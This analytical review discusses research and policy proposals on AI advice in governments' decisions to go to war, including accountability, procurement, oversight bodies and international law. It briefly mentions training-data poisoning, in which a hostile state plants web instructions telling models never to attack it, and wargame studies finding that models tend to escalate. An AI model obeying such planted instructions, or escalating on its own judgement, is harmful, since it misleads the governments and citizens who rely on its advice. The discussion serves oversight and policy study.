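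Another reply to any story of this kind is that bad intelligence long predates AI. Governments went to war in Iraq in 2003 on false reports about weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see the sources behind it. That is plausible, but one incident can't confirm it. Confirming it would require comparing error rates in reports written with and without AI.

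### What if the advice is good?

In January 2026, Erskine and Miller wrote that language models may appear to deliberate, exercise judgement and understand, but "possess none of these capacities". In their view, the models always make things up, even when the output happens to match reality.

By the end of that year, this was hard to defend as a description of what the models can do. In November, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann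 Hypothesis* (2026). A chain of reasoning that long does not come out right by coincidence. A language model produces its output by predicting the next symbol, but that does not rule out reasoning along the way. A cabinet needs to know whether the model's advice is reliable, and it can leave open whether the model understands the proof as a mathematician does.

AI's performance in mathematics is little evidence of how well it can inform a decision to resort to force. A proof checker can reject a false step, and the model can try again. No such checker exists for the claim that an enemy will back down, and a government that tests the claim by attacking can't undo the attack.

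Researchers have tested judgement about war more directly by giving language models invented crises. In 2025 Jensen and colleagues ran 400 scenarios on different models. Such studies have mainly found that models often tend strongly to escalate and are less predictable than people. This is a good reason not to let them act alone, but weaker evidence against using them as advisers, because a person can refuse a bad suggestion. The results may also be a poor guide to the systems a government would buy now, because no lives are at stake in a simulation and some of the studies used models such as GPT-4o mini, which newer ones have long since surpassed.

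If the advice became very good, some of the cautious arguments would be much weaker, above all the warning that leaders will mistake plausible text for knowledge. Automation bias is more complicated, because officials could almost stop checking the advice and the cabinet could still be better off. Suppose a system gets 100 of every 1,000 assessments wrong, and wary officials catch 80 of those errors, so 20 reach the cabinet. A better system gets only ten wrong. Officials relax and catch just one, so nine reach the cabinet. Complacency alone therefore does not show that AI makes decisions worse. It does, however, leave the cabinet exposed to an enemy who can cause errors deliberately, as in Deeks's case of the poisoned data.

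Other dangers would remain even with a more capable model. It could still reach a false conclusion from false or outdated information. During the Iran war, an American strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and Keating says the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system. The clash between unmanned vehicles in another of Deeks's cases could happen without a malfunction. Erskine's worry about misplaced responsibility also still applies, as does her point that a correct forecast cannot settle whether a war would be justified.

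When both sides expect to win a war, the weaker one might settle if it had reliable forecasts. But accurate forecasts could also start some wars, because if only one government has them, it may learn that it is a good time to attack.

Better advice from AI would strengthen the case that it can improve the decision, but would also weaken the safeguard that case relies on, which is human judgement. Holmes and Wheeler want people to keep oversight, and Vold wants the commander's own judgement to prevail. Both positions make sense as long as experienced people can often tell when the machine is wrong. If a system came to assess adversaries better than any ambassador, a president who overruled it would usually be making a mistake, and would have little way of knowing when overruling it was right.

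## Accountability and the project's recommendations

Erskine and Miller warn that opaque AI advice could leave a government unable to justify a war. Ministers could report that a system had rated an attack likely, but if nobody could explain the rating, the public could not judge whether it was a good reason for war.

One response is explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing how a model reached its output. Osoba doubts that technical explanations will settle who is accountable, and other contributors look for accountability outside the machine.

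### Three responses to opacity

Sarah Logan (2026), of the Australian National University, notes that democracies hold officials to account largely through documents. President Truman's library, for example, has more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. A machine-learning system produces no readable record of how it reached a conclusion. In Logan's view, people who demand explainable AI are trying to make up for the missing record, but courts already assign blame without complete records.

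Her model is the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the United Nations ran from 1993 to 2017. It was the first international criminal court to admit DNA evidence and satellite images, although its judges were experts in neither. When the tribunal tried the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, forensic findings from mass graves corroborated survivors' accounts of executions. In a later trial, defence experts attacked the prosecution's DNA methods and the credentials of the people who had used them. The judges found the evidence more convincing because it had withstood the challenge. The United States also supplied satellite images of disturbed earth, on condition that nobody discussed in court how it had obtained them. The judges admitted the images anyway, because they trusted the source.

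Logan takes three practices from these trials: corroboration, contestation and authentication. A government considering war could check a system's assessment against independent sources, have rival systems and officials dispute it, and keep a record of where the training data came from. A later inquiry could then examine what ministers had done to test the advice, even if no engineer could explain how the system produced it.

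This idea is practical because people's conduct can be judged without better explanations of how the machines work. But laboratories can test a DNA method on samples they have already identified, and no similar set of known answers exists for predictions about war. The tribunal also worked years after the events and had defence lawyers to challenge the evidence, while a cabinet may have only hours and will want to deliberate in secret. The satellite images are an awkward precedent too, since the defence could not question how they were made. Logan recognises that a technology company could similarly block scrutiny by claiming trade secrets.

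Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University doubts that technical transparency can make a war democratically legitimate. In her brief for Erskine's August 2025 policy report, she argues that technical transparency should not take priority over social and political transparency. If a government published its model and all the data it had used, citizens might learn why the model rated an attack likely, but not why ministers chose an air strike over sanctions or who had argued against it. Baggiarini asks for political openness only "to the extent possible", which gives a government a lot of scope to claim secrecy. Her point still shows a limit of Logan's approach, because an inquiry comes after the war and voters need some of this information beforehand, when a government has the strongest reasons to withhold it.

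Mitja Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* addresses what she calls the responsibility gap. A machine cannot be responsible for a decision, and the many people who build it and interpret and approve its output can each hold the others responsible. Her 2024 conference paper, *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility*, treats lethal force as ethically unacceptable if nobody can be blamed for wrongdoing. Under "proxy responsibility", a person or institution takes responsibility for the decisions of an agent that cannot bear it, much as an owner does for a dog.

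To make this workable, Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body that would advise on decisions to use force. It would be part of the military but have strong links to politics, the law and the economy. Its members would include developers, decision makers, lawyers, ethicists and people from civil society.

It is hard to see why members of an advisory body should answer for a war they had no power to stop. Sienknecht claims only that the body would create the conditions for holding individuals responsible. The proposal is also in tension with Erskine's own brief, where she insists that AI advice does not dilute the responsibility of political and military leaders. A minister might treat the body's approval as another reason to feel less responsible, misplacing responsibility in a committee instead of a machine. The body might do more good by asking questions and recording the answers. Even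 then, some members would be assessing systems they had built or used. Assaad and Williams suggest that governments consider an independent regulator instead, with the controls on nuclear technology as a starting point.

### Dependence on technology companies

These proposals assume that the state can control or at least inspect the system. Miah Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, thinks many states will be unable to do either. Her "architectures" are the data, connectivity, energy, computing capacity and skilled workers that AI depends on. A few companies dominate them. By one estimate, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure.

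Hammond-Errey argues that such companies could coerce smaller states, influence them or offer them incentives as those states decide whether to use force. A company might, for instance, withdraw a service during a conflict or support a potential adversary. Companies also run the platforms where citizens read about a possible war, so they could affect public support for it.

Companies have this power, but they may not use it to push a state into war or keep it out of one. For an ally such as Australia, dependence on American companies is hard to separate from dependence on the American government. Erskine and Miller note that in June 2025 the US Army commissioned four prominent Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels. Hammond-Errey recommends that Australia map the infrastructure it relies on, forecast future dependencies and invest in its own public capabilities where it needs them.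 These steps would be useful whether the pressure came from a company or from the American government.

### Who decides

Erskine's policy report contains 19 briefs, mostly addressed to the Australian government. Their authors disagree in places, and the report does not merge their advice into a single programme.

Jenny Davis wants "experts in the loop". She would put senior officers and intelligence specialists at the centre of the decision, with basic technical training and regular assessment in their own fields. She thinks a technician alone is not enough, because someone who understands the software but not war cannot interpret its output or foresee the effects of acting on it. Her proposal would improve the advice that elected leaders get, but in a democracy they usually make the final decision, and they may be expert in neither war nor software.

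Davis would also prohibit automating resort-to-force decisions. Deeks says only that states should hesitate to replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate. Accuracy alone would not be enough for her, because she also wants senior leaders to give clear instructions on whether domestic law permits the delegation. If a cyber-defence system identified attackers more reliably than any officer could, and its counterstrike amounted to a use of force, Davis would forbid the automated counterstrike, while Deeks might allow it.

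Deeks's rule works best for systems that engineers can test in thousands of trials, such as one that distinguishes missiles from airliners. It works badly for deciding whether to start a war. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) point out in *Integrators at war* that nobody can know what would have happened if a government had decided differently. Without that knowledge, nobody can count the machine's mistakes and compare them with a minister's. This favours Davis's ban for the decision on war as a whole, and Deeks's rule for narrow defensive tasks. But a narrow defensive task can also start a war, as in Deeks's case of the unmanned vehicles that fire on each other.

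### Training, and how much time to allow

Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo worries that governments will focus on training models and neglect the people who use them. He recommends a "challenge function" within Australia's net assessment work, which compares the country's military position with that of possible opponents. Its staff would routinely question AI-assisted intelligence, so that the habit was in place before a crisis. This might have helped with the false report about the Chinese ship. The function would work only if commanders and ministers listened, and they would soon stop listening to a unit that objected to everything.

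Erskine recommends teaching leaders that these systems work by statistical inference and that their outputs are "data-driven guesses". She also wants designers to avoid human-like features and build in reminders of the system's limits and the user's responsibility. This is a reasonable guard against false certainty, but calling an output a guess does not help a minister judge how far to rely on a particular system. People sensibly plan around weather forecasts, which are also data-driven guesses, because they know roughly how often forecasts are right, but hardly any such track record exists for decisions on war.

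Renic proposes an experiment in which researchers put decision makers through simulated crises in virtual reality and vary the speed to find the point at which people stop reasoning ethically or overriding the machine. The results would complement Lushenko's survey, which did not test how officers behave under pressure.

Renic also wants governments to deliberately keep some slack in their procedures. He compares highly optimised decision-making with the just-in-time supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some inefficiency gives people room to improvise when events occur that the software can't handle. Osoba supports governance programmes for military AI, but describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient ones slow a state's decisions and weaken deterrence. An opponent might attack if it expected to achieve its aims before the state could respond.

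The seriousness of this conflict depends on the kind of decision. A government planning an invasion usually has weeks, so another day of argument does little harm. A delay could be disastrous when missiles are incoming, unless the state's forces would survive and could retaliate later. Delay is therefore least harmful in wars that a government chooses to start, which are also the wars it will find hardest to justify.

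### How governments build and buy systems

Deeks wants the Department of Defence to write contracts that give it clear information about a system's data, training and limitations. Such contracts would also provide some of the evidence that Logan's approach needs. In her brief on language models in intelligence work, Logan warns that agencies cannot easily examine the training data of models they buy. Much of that data is English-language text from the internet, which makes it a poor basis for judging what people outside the English-speaking world think. She recommends common purchasing rules across the security agencies and a testing ground where they could try tools before buying them.

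Deeks also suggests that the Five Eyes allies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) test their systems together, sometimes as partners and sometimes as opponents. Engineers might then discover that one country's system treats another's routine behaviour as an attack. The tests could not show how a Chinese or Russian system would behave, which matters more for avoiding war.

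Müller and colleagues focus on integrators, the people who fit a finished system into the organisation that will use it, including project managers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines. Technology that works can still fail at this stage. In 1942 the Japanese navy's reuse of a codeword helped American codebreakers uncover its plan to attack Midway. In 2025 senior American officials discussed a coming operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. Nobody broke the app's encryption, but the officials had accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number.

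An integrator given an off-the-shelf language model would first ask whether the government should use it for decisions on war at all. If so, they would try to find out what data the developers had used, since a hostile state could fill the web with pages containing instructions for models never to attack it. They would log the system's inputs and outputs, require several people to verify its advice independently before any attack, and prepare a way to shut it down. These steps come from a list of ten "pillars", which runs from the initial decision to emergency plans. With such a log, commanders might have learned sooner that someone had used a chatbot to help write the report on the Chinese ship.

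The plan is weak because integrators have little power over the people they serve. A minister can overrule an outside consultant or dismiss one who objects. If the safeguards are tiresome, officials can quietly go back to a public chatbot. Müller and colleagues recommend better contract terms, mandatory training, minimum standards for the role, and regular discussions between integrators and users. Better contracts might make it easier for integrators to speak up, but a minister could still ignore their advice. Müller and colleagues also concede that many universities do not yet teach the necessary skills.

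### What states could agree on

Zala would limit governments' uses of AI-assisted warning data, giving priority to working out how to evade an attack and checking compliance with arms control agreements. He also wants risk assessments to cover early-warning intelligence from allies without nuclear weapons, such as Australia.

Zala recommends informal arms control between rivals, such as regular talks, agreed red lines, exchanges of information and unilateral moratoriums. Governments can begin these without negotiating a treaty. They would struggle to verify any promise about warning data, though, because inspectors who can count missiles can't see how much weight an officer gives to a warning on a screen. Talks could still help each side understand what the other's systems might wrongly flag as an attack.

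Erskine proposes "supplementary responsibilities of restraint", new international expectations about whether, when and how leaders may use AI advice when considering war. States would still have to agree on what these expectations are.

### Reception and the "blind spot"

The officials who discussed the drafts in July 2024 included the chief counsel of Australia's foreign affairs department and the head of strategic policy futures at Defence. Their comments did not bind the government, and the final report includes no government response. Official guidance has begun to address integration. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 Australian government technical standard for AI and a 2024 British defence directive, but do not credit the project with either.

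In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". States, international organisations, companies, scientists and civil society could contribute. Erskine submitted an abridged version of the project's recommendations, which the Secretary-General's report of June 2025 summarised over seven pages. This brought the proposals to diplomats, but the report compiled submitted views, so inclusion did not imply endorsement.

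Erskine and Miller write that their contributors' articles prompted and foreshadowed the UN's growing interest in military AI beyond weapons. As evidence, they cite the summary in the Secretary-General's report. That report appeared six months after the resolution, so it cannot show that the project prompted the resolution.

The two editors also argue that international regulation has a "blind spot" for AI in decisions to go to war. The American-led Political Declaration on military AI, which 51 countries had signed by November 2023, deals mainly with weapons and the law governing conduct in war. Erskine and Miller offer several explanations for the neglect. An advisory program does not look like part of the chain of actions that kills people, and the same model may have ordinary civilian uses. Governments also deliberate about war in secret and are unlikely to welcome limits on how they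 do it.

The Blueprint for Action, the non-binding document from the 2024 Seoul summit, is a test of this claim. It lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. It refers to the UN Charter as well as the law of armed conflict, and calls for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller see this as a cautious move towards addressing the decision to resort to force. Müller and colleagues are more critical, finding that both documents fail to distinguish between deciding to go to war and fighting one, and seem to address only the fighting.

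The editors' reading of the Blueprint is more convincing, because a lower threshold for conflict affects whether wars start. But it contains nothing specific about how a cabinet should use AI advice on a conventional war. The General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems doesn't cover this either. It is therefore fair to call the lack of specific rules a "blind spot", although diplomats had at least noticed the problem by 2024.

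Existing law partly covers the use of AI in decisions to resort to force. The UN Charter's ban on force applies however a government reaches its decision. Müller and colleagues suggest that states may also have to review these systems under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal checks on new weapons and methods of warfare. However, it is hard to count software that only gives advice as either. The Charter also requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, but it is unclear whether they would have to disclose that AI had played a part in the decision.
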